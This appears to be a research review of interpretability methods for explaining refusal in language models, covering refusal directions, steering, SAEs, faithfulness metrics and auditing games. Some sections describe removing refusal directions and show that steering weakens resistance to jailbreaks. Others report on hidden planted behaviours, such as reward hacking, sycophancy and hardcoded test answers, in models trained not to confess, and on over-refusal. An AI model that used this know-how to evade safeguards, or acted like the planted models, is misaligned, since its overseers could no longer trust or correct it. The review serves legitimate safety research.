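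The general proof uses the same idea. It fixes any behaviour near the input, then changes the model elsewhere until the score takes whatever value one likes. It follows that for any two local behaviours, such as rising and falling, a test that uses only the feature's score must satisfy

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1,$$

where sensitivity and specificity are the test's success rates on the two kinds of model. Ignoring the score and tossing a coin does equally well.

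The theorem requires a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood of the input and a class of models flexible enough to behave differently in the two regions, as neural networks are. It assumes continuous features, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for discrete features with more than a few values. It also concerns the worst case over all models in the class, which training might not produce, so they tested trained networks on eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the effect of small changes about as well as guessing. The theorem does not apply to linear models, and the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated.

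These results limit what a word score can predict about refusal. The score for "bomb" describes the change from a blank or neutral word to "bomb", averaged in a particular way, so it does not determine what the model would do if the word were "firework". Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly which question matters and then running the model on the relevant inputs, which here takes one extra prompt.

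## Tests on other prompts and other kinds of refusal

If the harmful requests behind a difference-in-means direction are mostly about hacking and the harmless ones mostly about cooking, part of the direction represents hacking. As a simplification, suppose that harm, topic and wording make separate contributions to each activation. Then

$$r = \Delta_{\text{harm}} + \Delta_{\text{topic}} + \Delta_{\text{wording}},$$

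where each $\Delta$ is the difference between the two sets' averages for that contribution. Adding more prompts from the same collections averages out the peculiarities of single prompts but does not shrink the last two terms. A comparison with random directions cannot detect them either, so researchers have to change the prompts.

### What else separates the two sets

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) decomposed a direction of this kind into features in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*. They paired activations from very unsafe exchanges with activations from safe ones, trained a small SAE on the differences, and labelled each feature by how steering with it changed the model's responses. In Qwen2.5-7B, the "unsafe" direction contained features for breaking into computer systems, explosives and human trafficking, but also features for describing a request as illegal, so it mixed several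 topics with a tendency to object to them. At one layer, steering with the whole direction mainly made the model write about cyberattacks.

One remedy is to use pairs of prompts that differ in a single phrase. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built such pairs for three reasons a model might withhold an answer: the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or the request is harmful. For example, they made a question ambiguous by removing the year from a mention of the 2006 film *Casino Royale*, and made another unanswerable by replacing *Pride and Prejudice* with an invented novel. They computed a direction from 64 pairs of each kind and steered Qwen3-4B on 128 other pairs. In all three cases, these directions changed the abstention rate more than directions computed from separately collected prompts. Random directions had no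 systematic effect.

Itai and colleagues conclude that matching gives better directions. However, they built the test pairs in the same way as the matched pairs, which gives the matched directions an advantage. Harm is also still confounded with topic, because they replaced both the action and its object. For example, one pair contrasts picking a front-door lock with drafting a weekly meal plan.

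Matching examples on one factor can also leave another factor that predicts the label. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, studied models that receive a photograph with a written request. In one set, every photograph appeared with both a harmless and a harmful request, so the photograph alone could not reveal the label, but the wording still could. A probe on Qwen3-VL-8B separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.94 with the photograph and 0.96 when a plain grey image replaced it.

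They then built groups of four cases by pairing a safe and a hazardous scene with a request to describe something and a request to act. Only acting in a hazardous scene is unsafe, so a rule based on the scene alone or the wording alone can rank the unsafe case first in at most half of the groups. Probes on two models ranked it first in 96% and 93% of groups. But probes on separately computed image and text states reached 93% and 86%, because adding a score for "hazardous" to a score for "act" is enough to put the unsafe case first. The experiment therefore shows that information about both the hazard and the type of request is present, but it doesn't show that the model combines them.

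A similar design for refusal would use both harmful and harmless requests about each of two topics, bombs and cakes. Each topic would then appear equally often in the harmful and harmless sets, so $\Delta_{\text{topic}}$ would be zero.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Kazei's experiments left open whether declining a question for lack of knowledge uses the same direction as refusing a dangerous request. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, tested this with 213 groups of four prompts that share a topic and format. In each group, one prompt asks about something invented or unknowable, another asks for something sensitive or harmful, and each of these two has a control that the model should answer. For example, the template "How can I find the phone number for …?" could be completed with a fictional person, a real private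 person, or somebody whose number is public.

Models also differ in how they learned to refuse. The researchers therefore used three chat models and a further-trained copy of each. Each copy was trained first to decline questions beyond its knowledge and then to refuse unsafe requests. The researchers also tried the reverse order, but it damaged the models' general abilities. This design controls only the added training, since the copies keep what they learned before it. The researchers also kept only groups in which all six models refused and answered as intended, so the results describe clear cases.

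If $d^K$ is the average difference between the knowledge refusals and their controls, and $d^S$ the same for safety, the cosine between the two was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed best. The extra training lowered it slightly in each model. Son and colleagues then split each direction into a common part, halfway between the two, and a remainder. They report lengths of 0.92 to 0.95 for the common part and 0.32 to 0.39 for the remainder. These figures add no evidence, because they follow from the cosine $c$ by trigonometry:

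$$\text{common} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}, \qquad \text{remainder} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}.$$

Two perpendicular directions would still have a "common part" of 0.71.

Their check on shared wording is also weaker than they suggest. Activations for the two kinds of refused prompt were less similar to each other than activations for the two kinds of control, and they conclude that the shared template didn't cause the similarity between the refused prompts. But a shared template would make the controls at least as similar as the refused prompts, which is what they found. They also subtract a matched control from every refused prompt, which is a better safeguard because it removes most of what the template contributes.

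A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their controls correctly classified 80 to 86% of the knowledge prompts, but a probe trained on knowledge prompts correctly classified only 58 to 63% of the safety prompts. One possible reason is that a probe can separate the knowledge prompts almost perfectly by relying on invented names, which are easy to detect, and so learn little that applies to dangerous requests.

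Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and specifies the reason in later layers. Steering with either direction generally made the models refuse more of the control prompts, which gives some support for a shared component, although the effect was small in Gemma. The evidence for the order is weaker. The knowledge-specific part grew sharply near the end of the network, but Son and colleagues did not correct for the length of the differences, which may itself grow with depth, and the gap between the two probes was already present in early layers.

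Itai and colleagues found much less overlap than Son and colleagues did between refusals for missing knowledge and refusals for harm. Their most effective directions for the two had a cosine of 0.19, compared with about 0.02 for random directions of that size. The prompts could explain much of the difference between the studies. Son and colleagues matched topics across the two kinds of refusal, while Itai and colleagues matched them only within each kind. Itai and colleagues also took their two directions from different layers, and their model wrote out its reasoning before answering, so whether it would refuse may not have been determined by the end of the prompt.

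Even at a cosine of 0.19, steering away from the harm direction changed how Qwen3-4B answered a question about a film character who does not exist. Itai and colleagues found that the model expressed doubt without steering but named an actress for the role when steered. The ambiguity direction affected abstention on questions beyond the model's knowledge but not on harmful requests.

### Recognising harm and refusing

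Comparing harmful and harmless prompts also confounds recognising harm with deciding to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by reading activations at different tokens. According to *HARC* (2026), the harmfulness direction comes from the last token of the user's instruction, and the refusal direction comes from the formatting tokens after it.

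Two directions taken from different positions could differ only because of the position, so the important evidence is how steering with each one changes the model's answers. Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request was harmful, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. For a harmful request, the correct answer is "Certainly", which sounds like compliance. Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction could make the model judge it harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of whether the request was harmful.

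This is strong evidence about the harmfulness direction, because a vector that only made refusal phrases more likely would not produce "Certainly". It is weaker evidence about the refusal direction, because "No" could mean that the model still represents the request as harmless, or the vector could just make negative openings more likely. In a discussion of the work, the researchers said that without the two prescribed answers, a model steered towards refusal may refuse instead of answering the question.

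*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a similar contrast in reasoning models. Steering a model away from compliance made it answer a classification question with "I cannot assist", while steering it away from perceived harmfulness made it classify the request as safe. Both papers therefore support treating the judgment of harm and the decision to refuse as separable steps. This matters most for over-refusal, because Zhao and colleagues found that a model may internally judge a request to be harmless and still refuse it. It would be plausible but wrong to explain such a refusal by saying the model thought the request was dangerous.

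### One direction or many

Arditi and colleagues found that one direction was enough to control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether other directions would work too. They trained vectors by gradient descent to meet two conditions: adding more of the vector should make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it should stop refusals of harmful requests without changing responses to harmless ones. They then searched for sets of perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ such that every combination

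$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

other than zero also meets the conditions. Such a set of combinations is called a concept cone, and they found cones of up to five dimensions.

A cone does not by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose refusal depends on a single score, $w\cdot h$, where $w$ has length one. Five perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt5$, or about 0.45, with $w$. Adding any of them to $h$, or any mixture with positive weights, raises the score, so we cannot tell five mechanisms from one by adding vectors.

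Removing a vector is more informative. If the activation lies along $w$, removing one of the five vectors lowers the score by only one fifth, since $(1/\sqrt5)^2 = 1/5$. That would be unlikely to stop most refusals, although the reductions could add up when researchers remove the vector at every layer.

Wollschläger and colleagues also point out that perpendicular directions can interact, because later layers may compute one from the other. They therefore searched for directions that stay unaffected in later layers when the others are removed, and found several that still control refusal. This is their best evidence for separate mechanisms. But they trained the vectors on responses generated using the difference-in-means direction, and trained vectors can exploit pathways that a model does not normally use.

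Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead varied the reason for refusing. They computed directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, incomplete questions, and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, which the researchers describe as geometrically distinct.

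The cosines are hard to interpret because ten of the categories share one set of benign prompts. If $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the average activations for two categories and $\mu_0$ is the average for the benign prompts, both $\mu_a - \mu_0$ and $\mu_b - \mu_0$ contain $-\mu_0$. When the three averages differ from a common centre by equal amounts in perpendicular directions, the cosine between these differences is 0.5. Two unrelated categories could therefore produce a cosine typical of those reported.

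Steering gave similar refusal rates for nearly all the categories. At the strengths used in the main results, Gemma 2 9B refused at least 92% of harmful and 93% of benign prompts with every direction, so the rates could differ only slightly. The researchers also report the same trade-off at weaker strengths. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete questions, which had no effect on refusal in Qwen-7B. The model's refusal rates for harmful and benign prompts both stayed near the unsteered 50%.

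The directions did change how the models refused. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person led to replies about not being human, the direction for incomplete questions led to short expressions of confusion, and several safety directions led to moral judgements or warnings about the law. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of SAE features common to many categories and a larger number of specialised ones. The results of removing directions support part of this explanation. Removing one category's direction usually stopped only a minority of refusals of harmful prompts, while removing a direction computed from all the categories together stopped most of them. In another test, removing the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on the categories unrelated to safety.

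Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, measured how many directions are needed to control refusal. They call a behaviour $t$-dimensionally steerable if control improves with each added direction up to $t$ and then levels off. The test covers both causing and suppressing the behaviour, and counts incoherent responses as failures. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one dimension was enough for refusals that result from safety training, but five were not enough for "general refusal", in which the model is instructed to refuse everything.

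The second result may depend more on which directions were chosen than on how many are required. For safety, Wang and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless ones. For general refusal, they compared activations at the end of completed refusals and completed answers to the same harmless questions. The general refusal directions may represent the presence of a completed refusal in the text, rather than the model's decision to obey an instruction to refuse. The extraction method also mattered for safety refusals in Llama, where two methods worked but principal component analysis did not. Principal component analysis subtracts the average difference, which is the usual refusal direction, before it looks for directions.

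| Work | What it measures | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Whether one direction can control safety refusals | It can |
| Wollschläger and colleagues | How many directions could each do so | Cones of up to five dimensions |
| Joad and colleagues | Whether categories of refusal have different directions and effects | Different directions and styles, mostly similar refusal rates |
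| Wang and colleagues | The smallest number of directions needed for control | One for safety refusals, more than five tested for instructed refusals |

These findings mostly do not conflict. One direction can be enough even if many others would also work. Joad and colleagues and Wang and colleagues agree that removing a safety direction leaves many other refusals in place. It is still unclear whether the alternative directions act through separate mechanisms, as Wollschläger and colleagues conclude, or through a largely shared one. The circuits that Cheng and colleagues traced are evidence for a largely shared mechanism, but only for three steering vectors and not for the independent directions. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that in reasoning models, the written reasoning also carries part of the refusal signal.

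### Side effects on unfamiliar prompts

A direction that controls refusal may also control other behaviour. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing the difference-in-means direction from Gemma 2 2B lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 55.8 to 47.8. Removing a direction they had trained with a penalty for changing harmless responses lowered the score less, to 51.4.

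*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves closely related behaviour, so a vector that reduces over-refusal should leave the model refusing harmful requests. Robust specificity means that it still preserves the related behaviour when the kind of prompt changes. The paper tests robust specificity with jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safety training.

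They applied five steering methods to four models. The training examples included refusals of harmful requests, to help preserve that behaviour. The table shows the results for difference-in-means steering. In the last two columns, a response counts as safe if a classifier does not label it harmful.

| Model | Over-refused harmless requests answered | Safe responses to plain harmful requests | Safe responses to jailbreaks |
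|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

General knowledge, arithmetic and fluency mostly held up as well, but resistance to jailbreaks fell in all four models. The other steering methods showed the same pattern. A researcher who made only the ordinary checks would wrongly conclude that three of these vectors reduce over-refusal and do little else.

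Goyal and Daumé suggest that steering a model to answer harmless requests also affects jailbreaks because the two have similar activations. In a two-dimensional plot of Qwen2.5-7B's activations, jailbreaks lay close to harmless requests. A simpler possibility is that the models were already less certain how to respond to jailbreaks, so the same steering could change many of those responses while leaving the firm refusals of plain harmful requests intact. The paper compares the steered models only with unsteered ones, so it doesn't show whether a random vector of equal strength would have done similar damage.

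Either way, a label such as "over-refusal direction" is too narrow. The vector affects willingness to comply more generally, which the standard harmful prompts didn't reveal because they were too easy.

### Fragile maps and changeable directions

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) showed that saliency maps have a related weakness, in that small changes to an image can move the map to quite different pixels while the predicted label stays the same. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) reproduces examples for three methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients. The changes don't have to be designed to do this. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), random noise on handwritten digits changed the explanations considerably while barely changing the classifier's probabilities.

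A small function shows how this happens:

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + 25\,(x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

At $(0,0)$ the gradient is $(1,1)$, so both inputs get the same score. At $(0.01,-0.01)$ the gradient is $(2,0)$, so the first input gets the entire score, although $f$ has risen by only 0.01. Both gradients are correct. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* likewise points out that a fragile map of a real network can be accurate if the network's sensitivity changes quickly from one input to the next.

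A difference-in-means direction avoids this problem because researchers compute it once and use it for every request. But it depends on the contrast set, so a different set can change the explanation even when the model and its refusals stay the same. Depending on the set, knowledge and safety refusals can seem to share most of a direction or little of it. Reading activations at a different token can also produce a harmfulness direction instead of a refusal direction.

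As with the gradients, each direction may correctly capture what separates one particular set of prompts at one particular token. It is a mistake to treat it as the model's reason for refusing in general. A direction that stays much the same across contrast sets with different topics, wording and sources is a better candidate for harmfulness. Intervening on it would still have to change refusals on prompts outside those sets, because a stable result can be wrong, as Eswar and colleagues' most stable row rankings were.

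## Tests with known answers and tests of prediction

A concept direction can be stable across prompts and outperform random directions but still be wrong, and for an ordinary refusal nobody knows the right explanation to compare it with. Researchers can instead put a known feature, fact or behaviour into a model and check whether an explanation method finds it. Yona and Greenfeld's image tasks and Liu and Chen's planted pathways work this way. Such cases are artificial, so a method could fail on them and still work on real refusals, or the reverse.

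### Recovering planted features

Korznikov and colleagues, whose frozen SAEs scored nearly as well as trained ones on standard benchmarks, also tested SAEs on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ of length one in a space of 100 dimensions and generated each activation as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i,$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is a random positive strength. About 20 features are active at a time. SAEs assume exactly this structure, and the researchers also gave each SAE the right number of dictionary entries and the right number of active features.

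They tried four SAE designs, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. When every planted feature was equally common, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the planted features. For example, only 3 of the 3,200 planted features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any direction in BatchTopK's dictionary.

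In a more realistic version, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore reproduce much of the activations while missing most of the features.

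By this measure, TopK did better than one would expect from the 43% figure. But rare features may be the ones that matter for safety. Researchers often train SAEs on ordinary web text, where a feature for a particular poison, or for declining a request, would seldom be active.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to the simplicity of the artificial data, because on real activations from Gemma 2 2B its frozen versions again scored close to the trained one. That comparison cannot settle the matter, because it uses the same benchmarks that, they argue, cannot show whether an SAE has learned real features. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active features, the average cosine between a planted feature and the nearest dictionary direction was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the other designs.

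The artificial activations may also be more crowded than real ones. They have 20 active features per 100 dimensions, while the SAEs that the researchers trained on Gemma 2 2B have at most 14. We therefore cannot use the 7 to 9% figure to estimate how many of an SAE's refusal features are real. But the experiment does show that a high share of explained variance is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

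### Testing the metrics

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, planted answers to test faithfulness metrics instead of explanations. They edited two copies of a language model so that both would give the same answer for different reasons. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both copies should say no, one because its edited knowledge makes her a researcher and the other because it makes her a lawyer. The "researcher" explanation is faithful to the first copy and the "lawyer" explanation is not, so a good metric applied to that copy should score the "researcher" explanation higher. The diagnosticity of a metric $\mathcal F$ is the share of such pairs that it ranks correctly:

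$$D(\mathcal F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z} \mathbb 1\big[\mathcal F(u) > \mathcal F(v)\big],$$

where $u$ is the faithful explanation in each pair and $v$ the unfaithful one. They tested seven metrics for written explanations on four tasks. None scored significantly above 0.5, their baseline for guessing, on every task and model. The table shows the results for fact-checking questions like the one about Rihanna.

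| What the metric does | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the explanation with filler | 0.824 | 0.280 |
| Cuts the explanation short | 0.752 | 0.416 |
| Adds mistakes to the explanation | 0.493 | 0.405 |
| Paraphrases the explanation | 0.561 | 0.563 |
| Compares word scores for the answer and the explanation | 0.559 | 0.598 |
| Checks whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer | 0.013 | 0.077 |
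| Inserts words into the question and looks for them in the explanation | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The scores near zero look worse than they are because the last two metrics return only a few possible values. The two explanations therefore often tie, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. A metric that gave every explanation the same score would get 0, not 0.5. When Zaman and Srivastava turned the filler metric into a yes-or-no test, its score for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.824 to 0.008. Much of this fall probably comes from ties, although yes-or-no versions also discard information that graded metrics keep.

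More worryingly, the filler metric ranked 82% of the pairs correctly for Qwen2.5-7B but only 28% for Gemma 2 9B, where it usually scored the unfaithful explanation higher. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that damaged explanations may be off-distribution, which is also the main objection to deleting words from a prompt. Paraphrasing keeps the text natural and was the most consistent metric, though only slightly better than guessing.

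Planted answers need checking too, because the edits that plant them can fail. If an edit worked, the edited model should assign a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. This was nearly always true for fact-checking, but true less than half the time on a task about analogies between capital cities. On that task, the metric that compares word scores got 0.318 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.939 for Gemma 2 9B, but neither result is good evidence about the metric if the edits failed.

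These metrics apply to written explanations, but the design would also work for concept directions. Researchers could train two copies of a chat model to refuse the same requests for different reasons. For instance, the first copy could refuse them because they concern weapons, and the second because they ask for step-by-step instructions. A good steering or ablation test should show a stronger effect for the "weapons" direction in the first copy and for the "instructions" direction in the second.

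### Models with hidden behaviours

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and other people try to find it without being told what it is. In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran such a game using a model with a hidden reward-hacking objective, and three of the four teams found it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), who summarise this result in *AuditBench*, point out that people cannot play again once they know the answer, so they used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor and gave it 56 models to investigate.

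Each of these models has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, agreeing with users who are wrong, or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method. The agent makes ten guesses about the behaviour and succeeds if any is right.

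With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding the best tool, which has the model continue many pieces of raw text and does not look inside it, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or change activations helped only on some models. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. After the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. SAEs helped little overall.

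Steering towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to misalignment that they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Explaining a model by steering it and reading its output can therefore produce plausible but false explanations.

The weak results for SAEs are less informative about faithfulness, because success also depends on how the agent uses the evidence. In a model that hardcodes the answers to programming tests, the SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming problems. These were a useful clue, but the agent asked generic questions about coding and missed the behaviour. In another model, features related to AI governance helped the agent find a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them.

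The known answer in these games is also a behaviour, not a mechanism. An auditor can correctly conclude that a model argues against AI regulation and still not know which features cause this. A tool can therefore help auditors even if the features it finds don't cause the behaviour.

### Does a planted behaviour resemble refusal?

Planted behaviours can be unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between the activations at each of the first five tokens:

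$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\big).$$

Steering with this difference made the models write text similar to their fine-tuning data. An AI agent with access to the differences and five exchanges with the models identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 exchanges but no access to the differences did so for 39%.

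The likely cause is overfitting. All the training examples share a theme, so the model can reduce its loss by always representing that theme, even when it reads something unrelated. Ordinary chat training left little or no such trace. Mixing web text into the fine-tuning data made the traces much weaker, although in one small Llama model it also weakened the planted beliefs.

Damage from training can also make a planted behaviour harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 models with harmless quirks using the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation directly into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens revealed the quirks better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge ($\rho = 0.76$) and conversational ability ($\rho = 0.61$). Training can therefore improve a method's results by leaving an artificial trace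 or worsen them by damaging the model.

The two groups disagree about the remedy. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data indiscriminately, because models trained on such mixtures wrote worse answers and less natural reasoning. They prefer to move the trained weights part of the way back to the original ones:

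$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}, \qquad 0 \le q \le 1.$$

The disagreement may be smaller than it appears, since one group mixed in web text and the other chat data.

Refusal learned in ordinary safety training is probably harder to explain than these planted behaviours. Developers usually teach it alongside many other skills, as in the chat training that left almost no trace. It may also build on behaviour already present before that training, since the base models that Kissane and colleagues tested refused about half of harmful requests. Refusal also depends on the request, whereas the traces of narrow training appear even on random web text. A method that finds planted quirks may work because of those traces and find nothing comparable for refusal.

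A closer test would plant a known reason for refusing within otherwise normal safety training. Kim and Kim's keyword experiment came close to doing this, but it also made models more likely to refuse harmless prompts containing words that nobody had targeted. Researchers would have to measure such side effects before treating the keyword as the right explanation.

### Predicting the model's outputs

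In Pando, another collection of models that Wang and colleagues re-examined, each model follows a hidden rule, such as one for deciding when to buy a car. Auditors try to infer the rule and are scored on how well they predict the model's decisions in new cases. A test of prediction does not need a planted rule, because researchers can run any model on new inputs and see what it does. Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps someone predict a model's outputs.

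Tests with people are expensive, so Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used language models as the predictors, or simulators. The models to be explained were text classifiers, including one that assigns short biographies to professions. The simulator first reads a description of the task, with or without a list of concepts that matter for each class. It may then see examples of the classifier's predictions, and finally it predicts the classifier's outputs on new texts. If $\Psi$ is the simulator and $f$ the classifier, the score is

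$$\text{simulatability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb 1\big[\Psi(x_i) = f(x_i)\big].$$

The simulator gets no explanations of the new texts, because these could reveal the answer. The baseline is the same procedure without any explanations.

With the real class names, explanations made no clear difference. The simulator, GPT-4o mini, could recognise a surgeon's biography without an explanation. The researchers therefore also ran versions with anonymous names such as "Class_0", where explanations clearly helped. Overall, SAEs ranked above the baseline, while two other ways of extracting concepts, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition (SVD), ranked below it. But in a comparison across three simulators, SAEs only tied with a method that used the classifier's individual neurons as concepts. The ranking also counts how often one method beats another, not by how much,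 so a method can rank high with only small gains.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the earlier work, reports problems with both versions of the test. Simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets when they saw only the task and the class names. The classifier had got half of the test texts wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. To reach 0.7, a simulator must match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, even if it matches every correct answer, since $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$. Simulators can apparently predict many of the classifier's errors just because they make similar ones.

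Explanations added little to these scores, even when their quality differed greatly. For the class "dentist", an SAE gave a concept with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while SVD gave one about professors and scholarship that counted against the class. On the group of professions that included dentists, the two methods each averaged 0.712.

Anonymous class names created another shortcut. The researchers added a deliberately empty explanation that used the real class names as concepts. For Class_0, the concept might be "surgeon". This reveals what the anonymous name stands for but not how the classifier works, yet it scored higher than every real explanation method.

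The paper recommends choosing more texts that the classifier gets wrong, including an explanation that only leaks the labels, and using tasks the simulator cannot easily solve without explanations. It also recommends using several simulators and enough repetitions, and reporting effect sizes. The simulators in its main experiments had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations. They would also be better at solving the task without explanations, so the no-explanation baseline would still be essential.

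### When metrics disagree

An explanation can do well on one measure of faithfulness and badly on another. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, measured models' explanations of their own answers to questions that tend to elicit social stereotypes. One metric, causal concept faithfulness, compares how much each concept in the question affects the answer with how often the explanation credits it:

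$$r = \operatorname{corr}\big(\text{effect on the answer},\ \text{rate of credit in the explanation}\big).$$

The other, normalised simulatability gain, measures how much the explanation helps another model predict the answer to a changed version of the question:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

Here $\text{acc}_{\text{with}}$ is the predictor's accuracy when it sees the original answer and the explanation, and $\text{acc}_{\text{without}}$ is its accuracy when it sees only the answer. The table gives the results for the unmodified models, with 90% intervals.

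| Model | Causal concept faithfulness | Simulatability gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 (0.61 to 0.96) | 0.006 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 (0.54 to 0.94) | 0.054 (0.00 to 0.11) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.622 (0.38 to 0.83) | 0.102 (0.01 to 0.19) |

Qwen3.5-9B's explanations have the highest causal faithfulness (0.780), but they removed only 0.6% of the predictor's errors. The two metrics rank the models in opposite orders. The intervals overlap, so the order could be due to chance, but the contrast between Qwen3.5-9B's two scores is harder to attribute to chance.

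This can happen because a correlation ignores the overall level of credit. Suppose three concepts have effects of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, and the explanations credit them 80%, 85% and 100% of the time. The correlation is 0.99, although the explanations usually credit two concepts that have little effect. An explanation can also name the right concept without giving the direction of its effect on the answer, which a predictor needs.

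Another disagreement appears in the same study's experiment with hints, where the question includes a remark that favours one option. The researchers instructed Qwen3.5-9B to ignore the user's opinion. Among answers that the hint still changed, the share of explanations that cited the hint as an influence fell from 0.225 to 0.019, while causal concept faithfulness rose from 0.274 to 0.475. The fall is clear, but the rise is uncertain because its intervals overlap. Both results could be correct if the instruction reduced the hint's influence but the explanations almost never mentioned the influence that remained. Reporting only that the instruction made explanations "more faithful" would hide that omission.

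### A prediction test for refusal

A prediction test for refusal would need to avoid the shortcuts found in text classification. Almost any language model can predict, without an explanation, that a chat model will refuse a request for bomb instructions and answer a request for a cake recipe, so these prompts can't test whether an explanation helps. The test needs borderline prompts, such as harmless requests with violent words and harmful requests in mild language. The model's responses to them should be fairly consistent but hard to predict without the explanation. If the model refuses a prompt half the time, no explanation can reliably predict a single response, so the simulator should predict the refusal rate instead.

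The simulator would make its predictions once with the explanation and once without it. A third run, with an explanation taken from a different chat model, would be a useful control. If that explanation helps just as much, the original probably contains information about chat models in general and little that is specific to this one.

For a concept direction, the explanation could consist of its label and some example prompts with large positive or negative projections onto it. The simulator should not see the test prompts' own projections, because those from a late layer might only reveal that the model is about to write "I can't", which would predict the refusal without explaining it.

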